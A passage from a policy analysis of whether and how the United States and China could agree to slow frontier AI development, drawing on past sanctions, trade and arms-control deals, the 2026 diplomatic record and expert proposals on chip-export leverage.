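| October 1994 | Agreed to lift the 1993 sanctions | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles above the regime's limits | Reports that China was helping Pakistan build a missile factory, August 1996 |
| November 2000 | Waived sanctions for past exports and agreed to resume satellite licensing | Not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons | Sanctions on a Chinese company, September 2001 |

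Part of the trouble was the definition of a forbidden missile. China advertised the M-11 with a range just under 300 kilometres and a payload of about 800 kilograms. It could fly farther with a lighter warhead, so Washington counted it as forbidden, while Beijing could claim it was not. The 1994 text settled this by covering any missile "inherently capable" of reaching both the range and payload limits. As algorithms improved, an AI agreement that limited training computation would face a similar problem.

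American law made enforcement harder by requiring much heavier sanctions for selling complete missiles than for selling parts and technology. The Clinton administration punished China only for the lesser offence. It never formally found that complete missiles had reached Pakistan, although a public intelligence report said in 1999 that Pakistan had them. A finding would have forced a confrontation that the administration did not want. A slowdown agreement with one severe penalty for every breach would give its enforcers a similar reason to ignore violations, whereas a scale of smaller penalties would be easier to use.

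Other disputes also interfered. In September 1992 the United States agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which Beijing regarded as a breach of a 1982 American promise to reduce such sales. Press reports date the delivery of M-11s to Pakistan to about two months later. The timing does not prove that the sale caused the delivery, but Chinese officials openly tied their restraint on missiles to American restraint on Taiwan.

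Washington then lost the power to withhold satellite launches from China. In 1998 the Clinton administration considered offering China more launches if it joined the missile regime. Congress was investigating whether two American companies had helped China improve its rockets, and it moved satellites to a stricter licensing system from March 1999. After the sanctions of September 2001, the launches that China had expected from the 2000 deal did not resume. From 2005 China launched satellites that European manufacturers had built without the restricted American parts.

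Hufbauer and colleagues give the case 4 points out of 16, for an unclear but possibly positive outcome to which sanctions made a minor contribution. They also record no cooperation from other governments. China did tighten its policy, publishing missile export controls in 2002, and there is no public confirmation that it sold more complete M-11s to Pakistan after the early 1990s. But Washington was still sanctioning Chinese suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme in 2024. The bargaining seems to have limited what Chinese companies sold without ending their help.

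In this case, China had to stop selling missiles to Pakistan but could keep building them for its own army. An AI slowdown would limit China's own technology, so satellite launches, or a concession of similar value today, would be far too little on their own.

### The ozone treaty and the World Trade Organization

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and foam. China stayed out at first because it planned to make many more refrigerators and had done little to cause the damage. Two measures persuaded it to join. From 1990, members banned CFC imports from countries outside the treaty, and they planned to extend the ban to products containing CFCs, which threatened China's exports. In 1990 they also created a fund to help poorer members switch to other chemicals, with $160 million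 for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined.

China joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1991. It received a ten-year grace period on the main limits and more than $1 billion from the treaty's fund over the following decades. It shut almost all of its CFC production in 2007, ahead of schedule. The treaty solved the assurance problem Schelling described, in which a country needs to trust that complying will end the penalty. The trade ban applied only to countries outside the treaty, so joining ended it. No single government could quietly keep the ban in place for other reasons, as Washington might with chip controls.

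Compliance was good but not perfect. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Matt Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the findings became public and Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. Identifying the breach took more than five years, even with air samplers around the world, while in Gan's main case a secret AI programme would need at most 12 months to catch up.

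An AI slowdown differs from the CFC phase-out because a developer that must stop training larger models has no equivalent product to switch to. Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and Chinese factories could go on making refrigerators.

China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) took much longer. Beijing applied to join the WTO's predecessor in 1986 and entered the WTO itself in December 2001. Existing members demanded lower tariffs, open service markets, and special rules that let them restrict surges of Chinese imports until 2013. In return, China got stable access to their markets, and Congress ended its annual vote on whether Chinese goods should keep normal American tariffs. The EU negotiated its own terms with Beijing and settled them in May 2000, six months after the United States did.

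China kept many of its specific WTO promises. Its average tariff fell from about 15 percent in 2001 to about 10 percent, and it usually changed its rules after losing a WTO case. But membership did little to shrink the state's role in the economy, which had been the broader hope. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative's office told Congress that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry on terms that proved ineffective. Washington imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods later that year.

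Once Congress gave up its annual vote on China's normal tariffs, the United States could no longer use the threat of ending them each year unless it passed a new law. Its leverage was strongest before China joined the WTO and fell sharply afterwards. A short, renewable tariff suspension, like those in the current truce, would preserve the leverage but give China less security.

WTO entry also had strong backing inside the Chinese government. Premier Zhu Rongji wanted many of the reforms anyway and could use foreign demands to overcome opponents at home. Officials in a willing China might likewise use a slowdown agreement to restrain their own laboratories. But opening markets made China richer within a few years, while a slowdown would postpone gains from AI in return for safety that is much harder to see.

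### Phase One and the limits of a number

The Phase One deal of January 2020 was far more specific. China promised to buy about $502 billion of American goods and services over two years, $200 billion more than it would have at the 2017 rate. In return, the United States halved a 15 percent tariff on about $120 billion of Chinese goods and cancelled a planned increase. It kept 25 percent tariffs on about $250 billion of other Chinese goods.

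The economist Chad Bown (2022) calculated that China bought 57 percent of the promised total, or about $286 billion. Two years of purchases at the 2017 rate would have totaled about $302 billion, so China bought none of the additional $200 billion it had promised. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain some of the shortfall, but farm purchases, which were less affected by either, also missed their target.

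Either government could complain, hold talks, and then impose a proportionate penalty. The other could retaliate only by leaving the agreement. Washington never used this procedure over the missing purchases, although monthly trade statistics showed the breach. The US Trade Representative opened an investigation only in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended. Verification is therefore not enough if the government that finds a breach does not want to act on it.

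One contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a September 2025 discussion among China specialists, argues that the purchase targets have overshadowed the rest of the deal. It contained more than 50 pages of commitments on areas including intellectual property and farm imports, and some of them improved Chinese rules. The planned second phase never began. The same contributor thinks that China learned from the experience, cut its dependence on the American market and built up tools for retaliation. If so, the deal helped make China a tougher negotiator by 2025.

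To make the purchases, the Chinese government had to get companies to buy things that many of them did not need, whereas an AI slowdown would require it to restrain companies. Beijing has considerable experience of restraining companies, and large data centres need land, power and official approval.

### The Iran deal and the American exit

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows that joint pressure and close inspection can restrain a nuclear program. Iran accepted it after the United States cut off dollar access for foreign banks that did certain business with Iran, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. China helped negotiate the deal. Iran reduced its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 percent and its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. The time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

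That interval corresponds to the response time in Gan's model. The limits on uranium and centrifuges lengthened it, and a cap on compute could lengthen the response time in an AI agreement.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, repeatedly found that Iran was observing the agreement's main limits. Donald Trump left the agreement in May 2018, 28 months after it took effect, and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. European governments wanted to preserve the deal and set up a company to handle trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction. European businesses feared losing access to American customers and banks, so the EU could not deliver the promised benefits without American support. Europe would probably face the same problem with any promise to China that depends on American technology.

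The Iran nuclear deal let any participant restore UN sanctions within about 30 days, without a veto by Russia or China. Britain, France and Germany did not use this process until August 2025, six years after the first Iranian breaches. China and Russia refused to recognise the result.

The case is also a reason for caution about success rates, because a verdict can depend on when the sanctions are scored. In 2014, Hufbauer called the sanctions on Iran a marginal failure, although he thought economic hardship had helped persuade Tehran to negotiate. A researcher scoring them in 2016 would probably have called them a success, and one scoring them in 2020 would have had to decide whether the American exit changed the verdict.

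Iran's economy was a small fraction of the size of its opponents' economies, and American factories could replace anything it cut off. China can do serious damage in return. It could also demand limits on American AI laboratories, whereas Iran could not demand limits on American nuclear weapons.

### Arms limits between near equals

In January 1964 Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which had about a quarter as many intercontinental missiles as the United States, refused. Formal talks began only in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had almost caught up. The 1972 agreements then capped each side's missile launchers and restricted missile defences.

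Beijing would have similar grounds for rejecting a freeze on data centres, since the United States has five to seven times as much AI compute as China. The Soviet precedent also fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Moscow closed most of its gap in about five years by building more missiles, but Epoch AI expects China's shortage of advanced chips to last until at least 2030. Waiting for parity would therefore take Beijing longer and might not work, so it has more reason to accept unequal terms than Moscow had in 1964.

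The most useful leverage in these talks was each side's ability to limit weapons that the other feared. Soviet leaders wanted to stop an American missile defence system that Congress had begun to fund, and Washington wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. Trade played a smaller part. The United States promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs in 1972, but Congress tied them to freer emigration, and Moscow cancelled the trade agreement in January 1975. The limits on weapons survived the quarrel because neither side had made them depend on tariffs. This is a reason to keep the mutual restraint at the centre of an AI agreement legally separate from any trade concessions that accompany it.

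The US and Soviet caps on missiles, extended by a second agreement that the Senate never ratified, shaped both forces until Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The treaty limiting missile defences lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Both governments could accept limits partly because an extra missile added little once each side could destroy the other. A lead in AI may become more valuable as it grows, so a small breach of an AI agreement could matter much more.

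### Where the statistics and the agreements coincide

Economic pressure has rarely made a rival power give up something it considered vital. None of the 12 American attempts to use it against the Soviet Union or China counts as a success, and the Soviet Union accepted arms limits only when it could get comparable limits in return. China made real concessions on missile sales, CFCs and tariffs, which it could do without weakening its own forces. Safety testing and a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons are similarly narrow demands. A freeze that preserves the American lead is a broader demand and would need American restraint in return, with trade or chips as a supplement.

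The sanctions data and the past agreements also both favour joint action, for slightly different reasons. In the datasets, sanctions with institutional backing do better. In the agreements, partners also affected whether there was any leverage at all. The availability of European satellites weakened the American offer on missile exports, while the European oil embargo made the pressure on Iran much stronger. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked because the main markets took part.

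The past agreements also show whether the government applying pressure keeps its own commitments, which the datasets hardly measure. The United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance, and stopped licensing satellite launches after offering them as a reward. It also withdrew from the treaty on missile defences, though with the required notice. These reversals were open and often followed a change of president or a vote in Congress. Chinese breaches, such as those involving missile technology, were often gradual and deniable. An agreement with Beijing would therefore need inspectors to detect Chinese breaches, and it would need to offer China benefits that survive American elections.

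## What Beijing says it wants and what Western governments can deliver

China and the United States already hold talks on AI, so what their officials say and do gives some idea of what each government might sign. Their statements are weak evidence because, as Fearon argued, a government that wants better terms has reason to hide what it would accept. A text that both governments publish is stronger evidence than one side's account of a private conversation, and an act that requires a government to give something up is stronger than either.

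### The diplomatic record of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May summit produced the Board of Trade and a loose framework for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Chinese and US teams held talks on AI the weekend before the September summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as part of trade consultations.

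The White House announced two AI results from the Washington summit, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which makes it the best-attested result of the year. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has made clear which incidents would count or what it would have to tell the other.

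Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said in a November speech that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the speech most fully. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarises the speech in the same way.

After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In one interview, he said that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could include a drone's choice of target. He also said in that interview that no "major military operation" would begin without a human, which covers far less (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent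 says*).

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit includes the agreement. In the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

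None of these results limits how fast either country develops AI. The channel is for incidents, and the military understanding covers how armed forces use AI. Exchanging advice on testing is weaker than even the compulsory testing at the second of Amodei's four levels. The channel could still help a later slowdown agreement, because inspectors who found something suspicious would need a quick way to ask about it.

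The next test is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in early December that Xi would attend, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two governments had not yet extended the trade truce beyond 10 January 2027, and *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) expected them to leave the extension for Miami. The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, so a limit on AI would fit poorly.

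Bessent is also the chief American negotiator on the trade truce. In September he said he was exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), which treats the AI talks as a separate subject. Neither government has publicly linked the trade and AI talks, but the same officials handle both, so exchanging tariff relief for AI limits would not need a new forum.

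### What Beijing asks for

China's clearest conditions for AI talks came in a post by the state broadcaster CCTV around the start of September. The Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, discusses a translation in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Such a post lets Beijing test a position without committing to it, so it is better evidence of an opening bid than of final terms.

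The first condition was to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". Beijing would discuss the threats but would not let Washington use them to hold back Chinese companies. The post also proposed joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the closest any of these Chinese statements comes to a limit on AI itself, although a rule on dangerous capabilities might not slow other AI development.

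The second condition was equal treatment. According to the post, Washington should investigate its own companies, publish the rules it applies to them and require outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress considers this condition mostly met. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the federal rules remain secret, and the Illinois audits would not assure Beijing about models built before 2028.

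China's complaint about chip controls is older and appears in most official statements. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to advanced compute. Chinese officials have not said publicly which controls would have to be lifted, or what limit on AI they would accept in return. The Shenzhen readout did not mention chip controls, although the American rule on overseas data centres took effect that day.

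That omission probably does not mean the demand has weakened. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, and Xi spoke in Shenzhen of managing disagreements the two sides could not resolve immediately. Beijing may prefer to leave the quarrel to its ministries and keep it out of Xi's dealings with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero of Natixis, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks China's most urgent need is to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". A promise of no new controls would be a smaller concession than an end to the existing ones, and easier for a president to grant.

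Xi's key demand in Shenzhen concerned Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. He urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in the relationship. He did not present this as a condition for AI cooperation, but Chinese officials linked missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan in the 1990s, and they could link AI cooperation to Taiwan too. An AI agreement would then depend on the dispute most likely to lead to war between the two countries.

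Beijing also wants a leading role in writing global rules. Xi recently opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress describes as China's answer to Pax Silica, Washington's AI supply-chain initiative. In his speech he promoted openness, which most listeners took to mean models that anyone can download. A slowdown agreement that restricted such models would weaken China's main offer to other countries, so Beijing would probably ask for something in return.

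### The answer to Amodei's essay

Beijing responded within two days of Amodei's September essay. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to work together. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the commerce ministry treated the essay as further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Stan observes that the ministry responded to a private executive as though he had announced White House policy.

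The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepts that pacing will need China's cooperation but openly seeks to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people see AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

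These replies focus on the chip restrictions and the American lead, and none of the quoted officials said whether China would accept an equal limit on both countries. The replies are good evidence that Beijing would reject Amodei's terms, but they don't show how it would respond to different ones. The Global Times chose researchers who agree with its line, so their unanimity is weak evidence of what Chinese experts think. Xiang's objection is still strong, because it identifies an assurance whose absence makes Amodei's plan a weaker bargain.

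The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published his own warning. He wrote that "certain nations and organizations" can now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which puts Chinese infrastructure at risk. He cited Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for American Progress makes the related argument that the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrolled American model more than a Chinese one, because chaos at home would threaten its rule.

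If Chinese leaders think this way, they would value American restraint highly, which raises *V* in China's condition for signing. But Chen was writing about hostile use of AI, not systems that escape human control. A government that fears a rival's weapons can also build its own, so his essay would support either a slowdown or a faster Chinese programme.

### Managing risks and slowing down

Xi has called for human control of AI at the launch of the new organisation, in Washington and in Shenzhen, and the repetition suggests a settled official position. But a government can keep AI under human control, as it understands the phrase, while training larger models every year. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many different senses. China could agree to manage risks by accepting tests, warnings and rules on use, but a slowdown would require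 it to accept that some systems will come later than Chinese companies could have built them.

China's record in 2026 shows the first kind of readiness and leaves the second uncertain. It also fits a less hopeful explanation from Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, who thinks the summits served Xi's goal of "dragging things out" and continuing to talk. A government with that goal would welcome dialogues and working groups but avoid dates and numbers, which matches the results so far. Delay would suit China if its chip production keeps growing, but not if its minerals leverage declines in the meantime.

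Better evidence would come from acts that a stalling government would want to avoid:

- Chinese regulators could delay a leading laboratory's model because of what it might do outside human control, without a matching American step. Some experts read Xi's speech on openness as a hint that Beijing might restrict downloadable models if they caused security problems, but no such restriction has followed.
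- Beijing could name a price, such as a specific cap on training in return for a specific number of chips. This would reveal something about its lowest acceptable terms, which negotiators usually try to hide.
- Chinese engineers could work with American ones on counting chips or inspecting data centres. The two governments could start with a trial at one site in each country, as neither would have to accept a cap first.
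- A joint text could contain a limit on development, even a loose one with no enforcement. Trump and Xi have not yet put even the military understanding into a shared text.

None of these would be conclusive, because a regulator might hold back a model for political reasons, and China could use a trial inspection to learn about American data centres. A delay to a model that Chinese companies badly wanted to release would be the hardest to fake.

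China's conduct under the trade truce shows how it might carry out an AI agreement. Beijing is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has delivered only a fraction of its other farm purchases, and rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, as saying that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once" and will act step by step. Acting gradually protects China if Washington changes course.

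Step-by-step compliance would work for some parts of an AI agreement. For example, China could open more of its data centres to inspectors each time Washington removed some tariffs. This approach would work badly for a cap on training, because Chinese laboratories could keep training above the cap while Beijing waited for the next American concession.

### What Washington says and does

American officials also put managing risks ahead of slowing down. In September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, that reason no longer applies if China is willing to pause. The Center for American Progress sees that possibility but warns that the American calculation might not change.

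Bessent's later remarks support the warning. After Shenzhen he said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is a reason to reject any agreement that narrows the lead, whatever China offers. A deal that preserved the lead would avoid Bessent's objection but face Xiang's.

Trump's public position is harder still to reconcile with a slowdown. In September he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. On the day of the Washington summit, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the remark. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the same summit,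 so Trump's description of the Chinese position was incomplete at best. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", but also said "we have to watch it".

The administration has acted more cautiously than Trump talks. According to the Center for American Progress, it has built a secret system that works like licensing for the most advanced American models. It used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it had OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in stages. These steps cost American companies money, so they are better evidence than speeches that Washington takes some risks seriously. But they delayed releases without stopping companies from training the next model.

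They could also help with Beijing's demand for equal treatment. The system does not cover Chinese models that anyone can download, so American companies face stricter American rules than their Chinese rivals do. Washington could publish the rules to show China what it already asks of American laboratories. It would give up little unless the rules proved weaker than people believe.

Washington took modest proposals into the September talks, including keeping powerful models away from non-state actors and asking companies in both countries to "police themselves" against AI-directed cyberattacks. If the United States has not asked for a slowdown, China's failure to offer one is weak evidence that it would refuse.

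### Who could grant each demand

| What Beijing wants | Who could grant it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No new chip controls | The US president | Divided officials and pressure from Congress |
| More American chips | The US president, through licences | Congress could restrict licensing by law |
| Chipmaking tools and memory | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Several governments would have to agree |
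| Rules that bind American laboratories equally | The US president for now, Congress for a lasting law | Trump's opposition to regulation |
| American restraint over Taiwan | The US president, in part | Washington needs Taiwan's help over chips |

Trump's officials disagree about chips. Bessent had spoken openly of differences between the Treasury and Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department before playing them down after Shenzhen. The division matters because the Treasury runs the talks with Beijing while Commerce issues the export licences. The Treasury also helped the State Department draft the November data-centre rule, so the officials who would promise China relief recently helped restrict it.

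The balance inside the administration can also change quickly. The administration moved to close loopholes in the chip controls after Jensen Huang, an ally of Trump, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. He has since returned to the job. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that any US position on chips will last until the next summit.

Bessent says the H200 is the most advanced chip China can currently buy with a licence, and he acknowledges "a paucity of orders" for it. A more attractive offer would probably have to include more advanced chips. Bessent says Trump has taken a "very firm line" against selling those, though Trump could reverse that decision himself.

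### Congress and the next president

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that the Democrats are signalling that they will push to enforce or restore strict controls on high-end AI chips. Both parties are putting pressure on China. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, a House committee report called for limits on investment in China's aerospace industry, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, and lawmakers were close to a deal to ban Chinese cars.

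The trade-status bill would do the most damage to an AI agreement, because it would take away the secure tariff treatment that China gained by joining the World Trade Organization. Even if it fails, it shows Beijing that Congress can undo tariff relief. Trump could veto such a bill, but Congress could override him with two-thirds of both houses, as it did in January 2021 on the annual defence bill. A chip restriction inside a larger bill that most members want could therefore survive a veto.

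A Democratic Congress might also want to slow AI at home. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, though one member's position is weak evidence of her party's. If her view spread, American restraint would become more believable to Beijing but less useful in bargaining. A party that favored both a domestic pause and stricter chip controls would give China what it wants most without getting anything in return, and would refuse to offer it anything else.

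Trump can promise the most for the rest of his term, which ends on 20 January 2029. He can approve chip licences, hold back new controls and lift some tariffs without a vote in Congress. The agreement in Gan's main case lasts 18.9 months, so Trump would be president for all of it if both sides signed by late June 2027. A short agreement could therefore rely on his promises, provided that he kept them and Congress did not intervene.

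Longer-term promises are much weaker. A successor could leave an agreement that Trump made on his own authority, as Trump left the Iran nuclear deal. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so approval would show that both parties accept it, but a later president could still withdraw, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Beijing can protect itself by asking for benefits that no later government can take back, such as chips already installed in China, but Washington has reason to prefer tariff relief, which it can withdraw. The more Beijing doubts American promises, the more it will want chips, which would also make it easiest for China to cheat on a slowdown.

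### Whether allies would move together

The 2026 talks have involved only Washington and Beijing, and none of their announced results commits an American ally to anything. The Center for American Progress expects Washington to consult its partners before considering joint testing with China. Washington would need more than consultation for any package that includes chipmaking equipment or memory.

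Relaxing controls on finished American chips would be the easiest step for Washington to take alone, because it licenses their export. Washington could not promise ASML's machines, Japanese chipmaking tools or South Korean memory, because the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments decide on those exports. It cannot order an ally to sell, though it can block some allied sales because American rules can reach some foreign products that use American technology.

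Commercial interest would push these governments to relax their export controls. South Korean memory makers have lost Chinese customers, and the Dutch toolmaker Besi depends heavily on its remaining ones. If Washington let Nvidia sell better chips to China, allies that had held back their own companies would have a strong case for letting them sell more too. The package could then grow beyond what American negotiators intended, and each extra chipmaking machine would bring China closer to making its own chips.

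Tightening export controls together would be harder. An ally that restricted exports to punish China for refusing an AI agreement, or for cheating on one, would risk losing supplies of magnets or car parts from China over a deal it had not negotiated. The Netherlands learned from the Nexperia dispute how quickly that can happen and how much its relief depended on Washington. South Korea and Japan would also face retaliation, and their governments would have to weigh it against a danger from AI that their citizens cannot yet see.

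The European Union could contribute to an offer more easily than to a threat. The European Commission can negotiate tariff relief for the whole bloc, but China would need to win over only one member state to block new foreign-policy sanctions. The EU might also ask Washington to drop its proposed tariffs on European goods first.

Taiwan has the most to fear from a deal between Washington and Beijing. Its factories make the leading AI chips, and Xi wants American policy towards the island to change in his favor. If Taiwan's government suspected that Washington would make concessions on Taiwan to get a deal, it would have reason to resist the whole agreement and seek support in Congress. American negotiators could reduce that risk by ruling out such concessions from the start, but they would then be refusing Xi's top demand.

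## Expert proposals for turning leverage into an agreement

Experts have proposed three ways to use this leverage: threaten China with tighter restrictions, reward it with chips, or offer to slow American development. In China's condition for signing, a threat affects the penalty *T*, chips affect the side benefit *B*, and American restraint affects *V*, the value of the slowdown itself. Most of the proposals are short essays with few calculations.

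### Threatening to tighten

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib assume that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. To reach this conclusion, they must also assume that throttling would leave China worse off than a mutual slowdown. This is plausible, because a government that refuses to stay second has much to fear from measures that would keep it there.

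Chinese commentary supports the claim about second place. Global Times' *US AI ‘speed debate’ should overcome Cold War mentality* says a slowdown meant to freeze an advantage "will struggle to secure equal participation". A second Global Times article, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, adds that Washington could use the language of arms control to write existing gaps into international rules. State media have reason to sound firm before a negotiation, but similar views come up in private. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers took to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

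It is less certain whether a threat could overcome this reluctance. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay published at the University of California San Diego, uses a test from the political scientist William Norris. Economic pressure works when the target needs the product more than the seller needs the sale, has no substitute for it, and faces a demand small enough to grant. Advanced memory and chipmaking tools have few substitutes. But the sellers also depend on China's magnets, and a limit that kept China behind indefinitely would be too large a demand. By this test, a threat is most likely to work when the slowdown is temporary and applies equally to the United States and China.

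Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) suggests how much throttling could hurt by comparing two American policies. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, Washington restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030.

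| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would leave China with 71 percent less compute than the transactional policy if its own chip production grows slowly, and 40 percent less if it grows quickly, assuming total American compute is about the same in every case. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s suggests that it expects quick growth, so it probably thinks strict enforcement would cause the smaller loss. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely drift between the two policies, because Washington fears retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing. A threat of strict enforcement would work only if Beijing expected Washington to be firmer than that.

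Washington could also make a larger threat, to cut off exports of chipmaking tools to China. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, the former US official Saif Khan discusses his new think tank's projection that if those exports stopped now, China could be making about 1% as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. Most of that harm would come years after Beijing had to decide about a slowdown, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to help impose the cutoff.

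Washington must be willing to lift any restriction it uses as leverage once China signs an agreement. Otherwise, the threat lacks the assurance that Schelling described, that compliance will end the pressure. Chipmaking tools are a poor choice because the officials most eager to restrict them want to do so permanently. Rented compute is a better one because Washington can restore access quickly and cut it off again.

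The strategy also needs an American government that wants the deal. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not accept permanent second place, Washington would have to threaten China to get an agreement that might end the American lead. If the government shares Scott Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead, Beijing would have good reason to think that the throttling was Washington's real aim.

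### Pressure first and bargaining later

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire argues for tightening controls now and negotiating limits much later. McGuire led AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National Security Council and wrote the article for CFR before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about dangerous models. He argues that it will not accept meaningful limits while it believes it can close the gap and does not fear punishment for cheating.

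McGuire's main evidence is the only AI safety dialogue the two governments held under Biden, in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also says Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. A single meeting is limited evidence, and this one took place before AI agents attacked outside companies in 2026.

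He lists three ways to change Beijing's calculation:

1. Washington could loosen its controls and let China catch up, then hope that China keeps its promises.
2. It could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls and widening the American lead.
3. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The first US–Soviet hotline and the treaty limiting nuclear tests followed nine months after that crisis.

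McGuire proposes maximum pressure, combined with a dialogue that covers only safety and excludes export controls. He estimates that tighter controls could widen the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to welcome talks that put "even modest constraints" on it, and would comply because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating.

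His estimate of the lead looks high. The Institute for Progress calculates that the top American laboratories, with about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, should be about 13 months ahead on compute alone, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the observed one. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, each adds about 3.25 months. Rhodium's strict policy, which doubles the national compute gap in 2027, would give a lead of about 16 months if distillation also ended completely. By the same rule, a lead of 18 months would require about 46 times as much compute, and 24 months about 170 times.

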